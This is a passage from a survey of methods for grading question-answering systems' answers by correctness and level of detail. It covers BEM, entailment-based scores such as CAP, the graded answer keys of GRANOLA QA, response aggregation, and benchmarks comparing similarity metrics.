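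Quiz competitions judge answers in much the same way. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal et al., 2024) adapts the rules of the quiz organisation NAQT and the television show *Jeopardy!* to score machine answers. Under these rules, "Europe" is wrong if the reference for the location of the Eiffel Tower is "France", but acceptable if the question-writer intended "Europe". Similarly, "2021" is wrong for "When did Joe Biden become the president of the US?" if the reference is "Jan 20, 2021", because the rules require exact dates unless the question asks for an approximation.

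Yona and colleagues would disagree, since they count "1961" as a correct answer to "When was Barack Obama born?", which is the same kind of question. Both sides accept that "1961" is true and less specific than the full date, but they differ over whether the reference sets the level of detail the asker needs. The quiz rules rest on the assumption that it does, which is fair to contestants who know the conventions. In a dataset, the reference's level of detail may only reflect how the data was put together. Yona and colleagues started from a dataset built by turning database entries into questions with templates, so each reference is as detailed as its database entry.

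Some graders avoid choosing between correct and incorrect by adding a third verdict. The instructions to an LLM judge in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) include a "partial answer" grade for answers that are accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail. They also state that a reference may contain more than the question asks for, and that the answer needs only what the question requires.

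### BEM, a classifier trained on these judgments

Bulian and colleagues also trained a classifier called BEM (for "BERT matching") to predict these ratings. BEM takes the candidate, the reference and the question, in that order, as one input and outputs an equivalence score. They started from the smaller published version of BERT, and training on 9,090 rated pairs took less than five minutes on Google's specialised chips.

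Exact match rejects every pair in this dataset, and on the test pairs that matched the raters' verdict 54.7% of the time. A useful metric has to do much better:

| Metric | Accuracy, cutoff 0.5 | Accuracy, tuned cutoff | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 70.3% | 70.9% | 0.52 |
| BLEURT | 73.0% | – | 0.64 |
| Token F1 | 76.0% | 82.9% | 0.69 |
| LERC (trained on MOCHA) | – | 80.7% | 0.68 |
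| BEM, symmetrized | 84.6% | – | 0.72 |
| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% | 0.79 |

BEM makes well under half as many errors as token F1 does at the usual cutoff, and about 40% fewer than token F1 does at its best cutoff. BERTScore and BLEURT do worse than counting shared words, which supports the argument that people judge answers by something other than similarity of meaning. BEM has an advantage, though, because it was trained on the same kind of pairs as the test pairs.

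Symmetrizing BEM, which removes the distinction between reference and candidate, lowers its score by about five points, so the direction of the comparison matters. The case for including the question is weaker. On one system's answers, BEM was right 89.3% of the time given only the two answers and 90.7% given the question as well. Adding the passage lowered accuracy to 89.5%, perhaps because few training pairs depend on it. The researchers estimate that only 2–3% of pairs require close reading of the passage.

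BEM also gives better estimates of how well whole systems perform. Human judges marked 96.8% of the answers from Luke, one of the three evaluation systems, as correct. BEM gave 97.0%, token F1 95.0%, and exact match 89.8%. With one reference per question instead of about three, token F1 fell by 7.7 points and BEM by 4.1.

BEM has a known weakness with answers that are more specific than the reference. In a small experiment, Bulian and colleagues found that it generally accepts added details, such as a middle name or a more precise date, even though a generative model may have made them up. If the reference is "1960", BEM may well accept both "July 4, 1960" and "July 5, 1960". This comes from its training data, in which extra details were taken from the passage and were usually true. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) follows the same approach with far more data, training a classifier on a million sets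 of question, candidate and reference.

### Entailment as the test

Natural language inference (NLI) is another way to capture a one-way relation, because it tests for the relation directly. An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). NLI models are trained on large collections of labelled sentence pairs, so a researcher can use one without collecting judgments of answers. The choice of premise determines what the test measures.

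Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, used the source passage as the premise and left out the reference. Their software turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place." It then rewrites the sentence of the passage that contains the answer so that it makes sense on its own, and checks whether it entails the statement. In this example the answer is correct, but the sentence doesn't entail the statement because it never mentions that Danson's character is the bad guy.

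An NLI model trained on general sentence pairs accepted 82.5% of the reference answers to answerable questions in one dataset, and rejected 78.5% of the answers that a system gave to unanswerable ones. Used alone, such models ranked answers poorly across five datasets. NLI helped when the models were further trained on converted question-answering data and combined with the answering system's own confidence. On the 20% of questions that the combined method was most confident about, the answers had an average token F1 of 87.1, up from 81.6.

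This test doesn't favor any level of detail. When asked where Dyrrachium was located, a system answered "Adriatic", and the NLI model accepted it because the passage calls the town an important naval base of the Adriatic. "England" would also pass if a passage said that Fiona Lewis was born in Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. But the test measures whether a passage supports an answer, so it can reject a correct one. Of 100 errors that the researchers examined on the quiz dataset TriviaQA, 42 were correct answers that the test rejected because the passage didn't contain enough information.

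Most later work compares the candidate with the reference, and the direction of the comparison determines how coarser answers are treated. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) tests whether the candidate entails the reference. A coarser answer such as "England" fails this test. A long answer that contains the reference and some explanation passes, which suits current models. On 3,000 answers marked by people, the test agreed with the markers 83.6% of the time, the same as GPT-4o as a judge, compared with 82.3% for BEM and 48.8% for BERTScore. Adding a check for whether the candidate contains the reference raised the test's agreement to 84.5%. The markers judged whether each answer matched the reference, so these results can't show whether the test is too strict with coarser answers.

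### Testing both directions

Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, argue that equivalence is only one of the relations a valid answer can have to the reference. They have GPT-3.5 rewrite each question and answer as a statement, and then test for entailment in both directions:

| Candidate entails reference | Reference entails candidate | Class | Candidate if the reference is "Oak Island" |
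|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | superior | on Oak Island, off the coast of Nova Scotia |
| yes | yes | equivalent | the island called Oak Island |
| no | yes | inferior | Nova Scotia, Canada |
| no | no | incorrect | Vancouver Island |

Yao and Barbosa count the first three classes as correct, though superior answers may get bonus credit and inferior ones partial credit. This scheme accepts coarser answers, unlike the definition of Bulian and colleagues. In one example, the question is where the body best absorbs iron, and the reference is the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. "The small intestine" is an inferior answer, and a human annotator had accepted it.

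They tested the scheme on five systems' answers, which people had already marked. For GPT-4's answers to questions people had typed into Google, the scheme's verdict matched the human one 90.1% of the time, compared with 76.0% for BERTScore and 96.6% for a second person. Of about 15,000 answers to these questions, 1,000 were inferior and 514 superior, so accepting both classes raises the systems' measured accuracy by 10 points.

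The human verdicts give less support for accepting inferior answers than this suggests. Yao and Barbosa accept all of them because the guidelines for human annotators allowed every level of detail. Yet rejecting them all changes agreement with the human verdicts by less than a point for each of the five systems. If the annotators had accepted all 1,000 inferior answers, rejecting them would have lowered agreement by more than six points on average. This implies that the annotators accepted only about half. The class includes partial answers as well as coarser ones, because a reference entails both, and probably some wrong answers that GPT-3.5 misclassified.

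Partial credit could help here. For each inferior answer, GPT-3.5 lists the steps needed to get from the reference to the candidate and flags any outside facts or assumptions. Getting from Oak Island to Nova Scotia takes three steps, one of which uses the outside fact that the island is in Nova Scotia. One scoring rule subtracts 10 points for each step, 3 for each outside fact and 5 for each assumption, so Nova Scotia scores −33. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that an answer people accepted outscores one they rejected, was 0.91 for these scores, compared with 0.88 for asking GPT-3.5 to rate the answer directly and 0.78 for token F1.

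Counting steps might separate "Essex" from "England" if the model reasons from the town to the county and then to the country, but it could equally go straight from Westcliff-on-Sea to England, or straight to Earth.

Testing entailment in both directions can still accept an answer that is more specific than the reference but wrong. If the question is where Fiona Lewis was born and the reference is "England", the scheme rates "Brighton" as superior because it entails the reference, although she wasn't born there. It also accepts "Westcliff-on-Sea, in Kent" when the reference is "Westcliff-on-Sea", despite the wrong county. *BALAR* (2026) uses a similar rule, which accepts an answer if there is entailment in at least one direction and no contradiction in either. This rule would also accept "Brighton".

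### CAP, a graded score from two entailment tests

The most explicit formula for weighing the two directions comes from Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*. Their metric, CAP (Context-Aware Precision), takes three steps. A small language model rewrites the question and reference as a statement $s_g$, and the question and candidate as a statement $s_p$. An NLI model then estimates the probabilities of entailment and neutrality in each direction. For a premise $a$ and a hypothesis $b$, the directional score is

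$$D(a \to b) = P_{\text{entailment}}(a \to b) + \lambda\,P_{\text{neutral}}(a \to b),$$

and the final score is a weighted average of the two directions:

$$\text{CAP} = \alpha\,D(s_g \to s_p) + (1-\alpha)\,D(s_p \to s_g).$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.85 and $\lambda$ to 0.30. Most of the weight therefore goes to whether the reference entails the candidate, a test that a coarser answer passes. A neutral verdict scores 0.30 and a contradiction scores 0.

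Suppose that the NLI model is always right and completely certain. With "Westcliff-on-Sea" as the reference and "England" as the candidate, the reference entails the candidate, so the first directional score is 1. "She was born in England" neither entails nor contradicts "She was born in Westcliff-on-Sea", so the second is 0.30. CAP is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.895. The same arithmetic gives the other scores:

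| Reference | Candidate | Reference to candidate | Candidate to reference | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westcliff-on-Sea | Westcliff-on-Sea | entailment | entailment | 1.000 |
| Westcliff-on-Sea | England | entailment | neutral | 0.895 |
| Westcliff-on-Sea | on Earth | entailment | neutral | 0.895 |
| Westcliff-on-Sea | Brighton | contradiction | contradiction | 0.000 |
| England | Westcliff-on-Sea | neutral | entailment | 0.405 |
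| England | Brighton | neutral | entailment | 0.405 |

The formula gives "England" a score of 0.895 and "Brighton" a score of 0, a distinction that similarity metrics have trouble making. But it also gives "on Earth" 0.895, because the reference entails "on Earth" as surely as it entails "England". The formula does not penalize answers that are trivial in the sense of Yona and colleagues.

The last two rows show the reverse problem. When the reference is "England", the correct town scores only 0.405, less than half of what "England" scores when the reference is specific. The wrong town gets the same score because "England" is consistent with both, so the NLI model can't distinguish the two towns.

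The weights are partly arbitrary. Yotkova and colleagues tried several settings on 1,000 held-out examples and chose the one that best reproduced their intended ranking of answer types. With equal weights on the two directions, answering "England" when the reference is "Westcliff-on-Sea" would score 0.65, and so would the reverse. Spearman's rho with the intended ranking would fall only from 0.594 to 0.580, so the data barely determine how much credit a coarser answer should get. The chosen weights also conflict with the intended ranking, which puts a correct answer with true additions above an incomplete one. On their benchmark, incomplete answers averaged about 0.84 and answers with true additions about 0.50, which reverses that order, much as the idealized scores predict.

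All of these scores assume that the NLI model has learned that Westcliff-on-Sea is in England, because the statement "Fiona Lewis was born in Westcliff-on-Sea" doesn't mention England. A model that hasn't learned this should return neutral in both directions, and "England" would then score 0.30, the same as any answer with no logical connection to the reference. If the model had wrongly learned that the town was in another country, the score would be 0. The problem is most likely with obscure places and people. Giving the model the missing fact would help, but the metric would then need a source of facts as well as a reference.

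The rewriting step matters because NLI models are sensitive to the form of a sentence. When Hoche and colleagues compared a full sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris." with the bare reference "Paris", standard NLI models gave an average score of 0.27. Rewriting both answers as full statements should remove much of the mismatch, but a difference in length alone can also lower the score. Pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." averaged 0.29.

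Rewriting also introduces errors. Annotators checked 1,353 of the rewritten statements in the CAP project and found 90% of them correct. For questions that follow several sentences of background, 33% of the statements were unusable and another 10% had changed the meaning. For short questions like the one about Fiona Lewis, about 11% were unusable or had changed the meaning.

Hoche and colleagues propose replacing entailment with an encoder that reads the question along with each answer. They train it to place correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect ones further away, using an LLM judge's verdicts as labels. This fixes the Paris and Madrid problem, but the training treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent. If the judge accepts "England", the encoder learns to treat it as the same answer as "Westcliff-on-Sea", and if the judge rejects it, the encoder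 learns to push the two apart. In both cases, the encoder doesn't learn that one answer is a coarser version of the other.

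## The case for references at several levels of detail

Entailment tests and trained classifiers mostly compare a candidate answer with a single reference. Other researchers blame the answer key. In their view, "England" scores 0 as Fiona Lewis's birthplace because the key lists only "Westcliff-on-Sea". If the key also listed "Essex" and "England", even simple word matching would give credit for them.

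### Other names for the same answer

Other names for the same thing are the easiest answers to add to a key. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) opens with a question about who runs Apple. The reference is "Timothy Donald Cook", so "Tim Cook" fails exact match just as "Tim Apple" would. The researchers looked up reference answers in Freebase, a large database of facts, and added every alias they found, such as "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Pro Player Park" for "Sun Life Stadium". For the quiz dataset TriviaQA, they used aliases that its makers had already collected from Wikipedia.

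They then scored the same model with both keys, and read 50 answers per dataset that only the longer key accepted:

| Dataset | Exact match, original key | Exact match, longer key | Newly accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 49.9% | 54.7% | 50 of 50 |
| Natural Questions | 34.9% | 36.4% | 48 of 50 |
| *SQuAD* | 18.9% | 19.6% | 47 of 50 |

The manual check matters because adding answers to a key can never lower a score. As Si and colleagues point out, a key that listed every possible string would give every system a perfect score. *CFMatch* (2024), a later classifier for answer equivalence, keeps alias expansion as an optional step.

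An alias list cannot mark an answer as less detailed than the reference. One *SQuAD* question asks in which French city a torch relay started. The reference is "Paris", but the database wrongly gave "France" as an alias, so scoring against the alias list would give "France" full credit.

*'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (Luo, Sampat and colleagues, 2021) deliberately adds coarser answers to the answer key for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. In 9.1% of the 600 questions the team reviewed, a synonym or a broader term could also have been correct. They collected alternatives for each reference from word databases and embeddings, then substituted each alternative into 50 sentences containing the reference. They kept the alternative if the original sentences entailed the new ones with an average score of at least 0.5, according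 to an entailment model. A sentence about a batter entails the same sentence about a player, so "player" joined "batsman" and "hitter" on the list for "batter". With these lists, the accuracy of the model LXMERT rose from 60.1% to 64.6%. But an alternative's credit is its average entailment score, so a broad term that the reference certainly entails can earn as much as a precise synonym.

### GRANOLA QA, an ordered answer key

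In GRANOLA QA, short for "granularity of labels", Yona and colleagues give each question a sequence of answer sets $A_1, \dots, A_\ell$, ordered from finest to coarsest. Coarser answers get less credit. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, $A_1$ contains "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican", while "London" could be in $A_2$ and "UK" in $A_3$.

To score a candidate, the software finds the first set that contains a match, meaning an answer whose token F1 with the candidate exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If that set is $A_i$, the candidate gets two scores:

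$$\text{accuracy} = 1, \qquad \text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda(i-1)}.$$

If no set contains a match, both scores are 0. The number $\lambda$ controls how quickly credit falls from one level to the next. The key for Fiona Lewis's birthplace is Westcliff-on-Sea, then Essex, then England, which gives:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Informativeness, λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westcliff-on-Sea | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
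| Essex | 1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| England | 1 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Brighton | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on Earth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Similarity scores have trouble producing this order. The method also avoids a weakness of entailment tests, which accept "on Earth" as readily as "England". It does so because the people or models that write the key can leave out trivial answers.

On the other hand, the key has to list every acceptable level. "The United Kingdom" and "Southend-on-Sea", the larger place that includes Westcliff, are both true but missing from this key, so they score 0, like "Brighton". Credit also depends on an answer's position in the list. If Essex were not in the key, "England" would be worth 0.61 instead of 0.37 at the same $\lambda$. Ellinger and colleagues found that 22% of the questions in this dataset have two levels, 62% have three and 14% have four, which is one reason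 "England" can earn different amounts on different questions.

Word matching also still causes errors. One question asks where Tilly Armstrong died. The original reference is "Carshalton", and the next level is "London Borough of Sutton". Yona and colleagues list the candidate "London" as a match for the second level, with a token F1 of 0.40. They don't state the value of $\tau$, but it must be below 0.40 if this counts as a match. A threshold that low would also accept "London Borough of Camden", a wrong answer with an F1 of 0.75.

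### How GRANOLA-EQ was built and checked

Writing several answers by hand for thousands of questions would be expensive, so Yona and colleagues automated it. They started from the test questions in EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions built from templates. They dropped question types whose answers were already broad, such as which continent a country is on, and kept 16.

For each question, the software looks up the entities in the question and the answer in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and retrieves a short description of each. It uses short descriptions because the full records contain too much irrelevant detail. A language model, PaLM 2-L, then receives the question, the answer and the two descriptions, and writes progressively coarser answers, with instructions to stop before they become trivial. For example, one question asks who translated the play *Neel Darpan* into English.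 The answer is Michael Madhusudan Dutta, whom Wikidata describes as a "Bengali poet and dramatist". From this description, a model can produce the coarser answer "an Indian poet".

The model also uses what it learned in training. For a man who died in Paris, it added "Île-de-France" between "Paris" and "France", though the description said only that Paris is the capital of France.

Most of the problems came from looking up names. About 30% of the names matched more than one Wikidata entry. "Berlin", for instance, matches the German capital and places in Ohio, Massachusetts and Maryland. The software chose the entry with the lowest identification number, which works for Berlin but gives the Los Angeles neighborhood for the book *Hollywood*. The researchers therefore asked a language model whether each description fitted its question and removed 1,409 questions where it probably didn't. They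 also deleted answers such as "person" and "university". The finished dataset, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each.

In a manual check of 124 of the questions, with 358 answers in all, every answer was factually correct. In 6% of cases an answer was trivial, such as "a music label" when the question was which label represents the singer Sarah Buxton. In 9% the order was wrong, as when "a public university" came before the more specific "a public university in Utah".

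The check shows that the answers are true, but not that they are useful. When the question asks for August von Hayek's child, the coarser version of "Friedrich Hayek" is "an economist". This passes the test for triviality, since nobody could produce it from "Who is [X]'s child?" alone, but it describes a person when the question asks for a name. Unlike places, people's names mostly don't have natural levels of detail that people use in conversation.

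### Response aggregation and the knowledge evaluation gap

Yona and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 without giving them sources to consult. With ordinary decoding, in which the model writes its single most likely answer, accuracy was about 5 points higher under the multi-level key than under the original key. Most wrong answers were wrong at every level of detail, because the models gave specific answers even when they didn't know the specifics.

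An example with ChatGPT shows the pattern. The researchers asked when the economist Mark Bils was born, and repeated attempts gave "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". All three are wrong, since he was born on December 1, 1958, but they agree on the correct year. This led the researchers to a method called Decoding with Response Aggregation, or DRAG:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they can differ.
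2. Ask a language model for the most specific answer that is consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common.

DRAG should return "1958" for Mark Bils, though GRANOLA-EQ contains no questions about dates. DRAG's accuracy was nearly 20 points higher under the multi-level key than under the original. The researchers call this difference the knowledge evaluation gap, meaning knowledge that a model has but standard scoring and decoding hide. BLEURT, which scored against only the finest answer, did not reveal the coarser correct answers.

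The figure of nearly 20 points compares two ways of scoring the same answers. It is not the improvement that DRAG makes over ordinary decoding, which is smaller. For the medium-sized model, the published percentages give roughly this breakdown, with the first row worked out by subtraction:

| Outcome, PaLM 2-M | Ordinary decoding | DRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the finest answer | 45% | 37% |
| Matches only a coarser answer | 5% | 20% |
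| Wrong | 50% | 36% |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 7% |

The share of questions answered correctly at some level of detail rises from 50% to 57%, and the share answered wrongly falls by 14 points. But about 8% fewer of all questions get the most detailed answer, because aggregation can discard correct details. The prompt for the second step includes an example in which "Hamburg", "Hamburg", "Bonn" and "Berlin" become "Germany", which loses the city if Hamburg was right.

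Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the credit for a coarser answer. Yona and colleagues report that DRAG improves informativeness as well as accuracy. If every coarser match in the table is at the second level and earns credit $w$, ordinary decoding scores $45 + 5w$ and DRAG scores $37 + 20w$. DRAG scores higher only if $w$ is above about 0.53, which means $\lambda$ is below about 0.63. Its score is slightly higher at $\lambda = 0.5$ and lower at $\lambda = 1$. We can't determine $\lambda$ from the data, because it expresses how much the asker loses by getting less detail.

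### Knowledge or a good guess

Yona and colleagues sorted the questions by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets. As subjects became more obscure, the accuracy of PaLM 2-L with DRAG fell steeply under the original key but levelled off under the multi-level key. This plateau did not appear with ordinary decoding. They conclude that the model's knowledge of obscure people and places is less detailed rather than absent.

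Guessing could produce the same plateau. The researchers acknowledge that a model might answer "Russia" for someone with a Russian-sounding name, while it is much less likely to guess the city correctly. Their triviality test doesn't detect such guesses because it blanks out the name, which is what suggests the country.

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) gives direct evidence that older models guess in this way, with examples of sentences about citizenship that models complete from the name alone. GPT-2 XL called Hirashima Hideyoshi a citizen of Japan, and Llama 2 7B called Ha Songmin a South Korean. Aggregation doesn't filter out such guesses. If a model has no information about a person except a Russian-sounding name, it may answer with a different Russian city each time, and DRAG would aggregate these answers into "Russia".

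A fair test would measure how often a model gets the country right from the name alone, and subtract that from its score. Yona and colleagues suggest asking for reasoning or evidence with the answer, but did not test this. Until someone measures the effect, the plateau is an upper limit on what PaLM 2 knew about obscure subjects. A score at that level is weaker evidence of a model's knowledge than the same score on well-known subjects, where more of the correct answers are specific.

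### Less detail as a strategy in newer models

The PaLM 2 results date from 2024, and Google has since replaced those models several times. Later researchers have mostly taken up the idea behind DRAG, that a model should give less detail when it is unsure.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, sampled 100 answers per question from Meta's Llama 3 8B, grouped them, and had GPT-4o write progressively broader claims, each covering more of the groups. They then used a set of questions with known answers to determine how broad a claim had to be to reach a chosen accuracy. They scored the results with an LLM judge, changing its instructions so that it would not penalise answers less specific than the reference.

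Their examples show why a scorer that accepts true answers at any level of detail also needs to measure informativeness. As the required confidence rose, a version of Llama trained on these claims changed one man's birth date from a full date to the year, and then to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". That last claim is unlikely to be wrong, but it gives the asker no useful information.

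Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, found a way to measure informativeness without choosing a decay rate. They count how many people or things fit a claim. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all people and $\mathcal{E}_c$ the set of people for whom claim $c$ is true, the information in the claim is

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |\mathcal{E}_c|}{\log |\mathcal{E}|}.$$

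Wikidata contained 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. A claim that is true of everyone, such as "born on Earth", scores 0. If Wikidata listed 100 people born in Westcliff-on-Sea, that birthplace would score 0.72, and "born in England" would score 39% as much, close to the 0.37 it gets at $\lambda = 0.5$. The counts reflect who has a Wikidata entry, so a birthplace with few famous natives scores as more informative than it is. The score also measures only how informative a claim is, so correctness needs a separate check.

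The same researchers tested GPT-5.2 and four open models on long answers such as biographies. Their method splits an answer into single claims, asks the model how confident it is in each, and replaces doubtful claims with less specific ones. They also adapted DRAG to long answers for comparison. At the same amount of retained information, DRAG's error rate was on average 16 points higher than their method's on one benchmark and 26 points higher on the other.

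Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, let the model keep each claim, make it coarser or leave it out. A supported claim scores 1 in full detail and 0.6 in coarser form, an omitted claim scores 0, and an unsupported claim scores −1. On 11,705 claims by GPT-5.4, the average rose from 0.846 for the original answers to 0.913, compared with 0.902 when doubtful claims were only deleted. Coarser claims added little because they were rare, making up only about 2% of claims, judging from the published figures. GPT-5.4's original claims were also 92% supported, which left much less room for improvement than with PaLM 2 on GRANOLA-EQ. As with $\lambda$, the researchers chose the value of 0.6 themselves.

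Some current benchmarks have a separate verdict for answers with too little detail. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, present 6,000 difficult questions that an LLM judge marks as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Partially correct" is for accurate and nearly complete answers at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference is "24.8". The benchmark's main score is

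$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}},$$

so a partially correct answer counts for 0, the same as "I don't know". This is still enough to change rankings. Take again the system with 50 matching answers and 45 wrong ones, and the more cautious one with 45 and 35. Exact match ranks the first higher, but if the judge marks the coarser answers as partially correct, the index ranks the second higher, 10 to 5. But a judge might not consider "England" nearly complete when the reference is a town. Jackson and colleagues also reduce the problem at its source, because their questions state the required format, such as one decimal place.

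*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives partial credit for points that are right but imprecise. Its judge compares a long answer with a list of required points and counts a point as partly met if, for example, the answer gives the correct genus but not the species. An answer loses more credit for contradicting a point than for leaving it out.

### Category hierarchies for questions about images

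Visual question answering has a ready source of answers ordered from general to specific, because researchers have already arranged the categories of objects in images into trees. WUPS, an early score, rates two words by how much of their path through such a tree they share. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) gives the example that "bird" and "eagle" get a rating close to 1, while "bird" and "dog" get a lower one. The survey also describes a drawback: "black" can earn credit when the answer is "red", because both are colors.

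*Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two scores, which compare the path of categories from the top of the tree down to the reference with the path down to the candidate. Hierarchical precision is the share of the candidate's path that is also on the reference's path, and hierarchical recall is the share of the reference's path that is also on the candidate's. When the image shows a train, "a mode of transport" has a precision of 1.00 because nothing in it is wrong, and a recall of 0.75 because it leaves out detail.

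The method works for places too. Suppose the tree runs from Earth to England to Essex to Westcliff-on-Sea, with Brighton under East Sussex:

| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 | GRANOLA informativeness, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westcliff-on-Sea | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Essex | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| England | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
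| Brighton | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Precision separates true answers from false ones, and recall measures their detail. F1 combines the two and blurs this distinction, since "Brighton" gets half credit for being in the right country. A tree also supplies levels of detail that a handwritten answer key might miss. But models answer in free text, so software has to find the right place in the tree for each answer. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compared several methods for doing this, which often put the same answer in different places.

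Recent results on images run the opposite way to those of PaLM 2. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) reports that current models are mostly correct when identifying things like cars and aircraft, but tend to give generic answers. The researchers suggest that this may be a bias from pretraining, where generic concepts appear far more often than specific ones. They treat the best of 64 attempts as a level of detail that training could steer a model towards, though a fair number of even those answers were too broad, particularly for very fine-grained categories. Accepting correct answers at any level of detail would overrate these models, and only a measure of detail would show the problem.

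A coarse answer may also come from a vague question. Ging, Bravo and Brox (2024), in *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets*, therefore ask a follow-up question. If the reference is "Newfoundland dog" and the model answers "dog", the software finds the broader category closest to the answer and asks, "What type of dog is this?" To avoid giving away part of the answer, it names the category only if the model's answer was similar enough to it, and otherwise asks about an "object". In the Fiona Lewis example, the follow-up to "England" would be "Where in England?" A model that had left out the town because the question didn't ask for it could then supply it. But failing the follow-up would not show that "England" was a lucky guess, because a model that knew only the country would fail too.

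## Whether similarity scores separate correct, partial and wrong answers

The program in *Automated Feedback Generation for a Chemistry Database and Abstracting Exercise* (2023) uses two fixed cutoffs to convert similarity scores into marks. A student's text earns a full mark if its cosine similarity to the correct text is above 0.9, half a mark if it is between 0.65 and 0.9, and no mark if it is below 0.65.

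Grading answers by similarity score works only if correct, partial and wrong answers fall into separate score ranges, and those ranges stay the same across question types. Correlations like those reported for SAS and SMILE don't show that either condition holds. A metric can correlate well with human marks and still give partial and wrong answers the same scores. Several research groups have since compared the scores of the three kinds of answer directly.

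### Eight kinds of answer

Yotkova and colleagues, who designed the CAP metric, also built the most detailed test, a benchmark called CAP-Correctness. Each of its 8,827 examples has a question, a reference answer, a candidate answer and one of eight class labels. The questions come from three multiple-choice collections, ranging from elementary school to undergraduate level, with the answer choices removed. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the candidates, using a different instruction for each class. The table lists the classes from best to worst, with invented candidates for the question "Name three cities in Europe" and the reference "Paris, Rome and Vienna".

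| Class | Example candidate |
|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome and Vienna |
| Equivalent | the capitals of France, Italy and Austria |
| Alternative-correct | Oslo, Lisbon and Athens |
| Correct with true additions | Paris, Rome and Vienna, which are all capitals |
| Partial | Paris and Rome |
| Correct with false additions | Paris, Rome, Vienna and Cairo |
| Wrong | Cairo, Tunis and Beirut |
| Contradictory | Europe has no cities |

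The top three classes count as equally good, which leaves 25 pairs of classes with a definite order. Two annotators relabelled 1,638 of the examples, and their labels matched the intended ones with a kappa of 0.779. Each annotator labelled different examples, so nobody has measured how well people agree on these classes.

Yotkova and colleagues tested each metric by taking pairs of answers from different classes and counting how often the better answer scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. The metrics included ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and COMET, which was trained on human ratings of translations.

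| Metric | All pairs | Equivalent above partial | True additions above false ones | Alternative-correct above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 55% | 23% | 28% | 36% |
| BERTScore | 56% | 52% | 31% | 57% |
| COMET | 61% | 47% | 42% | 61% |
| CAP | 78% | 60% | 69% | 73% |

BERTScore is barely better than guessing overall, and it does not separate full paraphrases from answers with something missing. This is partly because the model was told to write partial answers by reproducing some of the information in the reference, which usually means reusing its words, and to write equivalent answers in different words. A metric that counts shared words will therefore tend to score partial answers higher, as ROUGE-L does. BERTScore matches words of similar meaning, but this only offsets the bias.

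These results are a limited test of similarity scoring in general. The comparison leaves out cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, SAS, BLEURT and LLM judges. Its only embedding-based metric is default BERTScore, and Risch and colleagues had already found that BERTScore does much better with embeddings from a model trained on similarity ratings. The same team also designed CAP, built the benchmark, chose the order of the classes, and tuned CAP on part of the data.

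The alternative-correct class is unfair to any metric that sees only one reference, since the reference "Paris, Rome and Vienna" doesn't show that Oslo is also in Europe. That class appears in five of the 25 ordered pairs. In the column on additions, a similarity metric should score about 50%, because closeness to the reference gives no reason to prefer a true addition to a false one. BERTScore gets 31%, so the false additions probably differed from the true ones in some incidental way, such as length.

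The partial answers are also mostly ones with missing items, because the model was instructed to give a subset of the reference's information. In the paper's example, a partial answer names two cities when the question asks for three. A coarser answer includes every item but gives less detail about each, so these figures can't show how similarity metrics treat coarser answers.

Yotkova and colleagues also tested CAP on answers that models gave without being told to be partial or wrong. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B each answered 1,000 of the questions, and people sorted the answers into the same eight classes. The table compares CAP's average scores on these answers with those on the benchmark.

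| Class | Benchmark | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Alternative-correct | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
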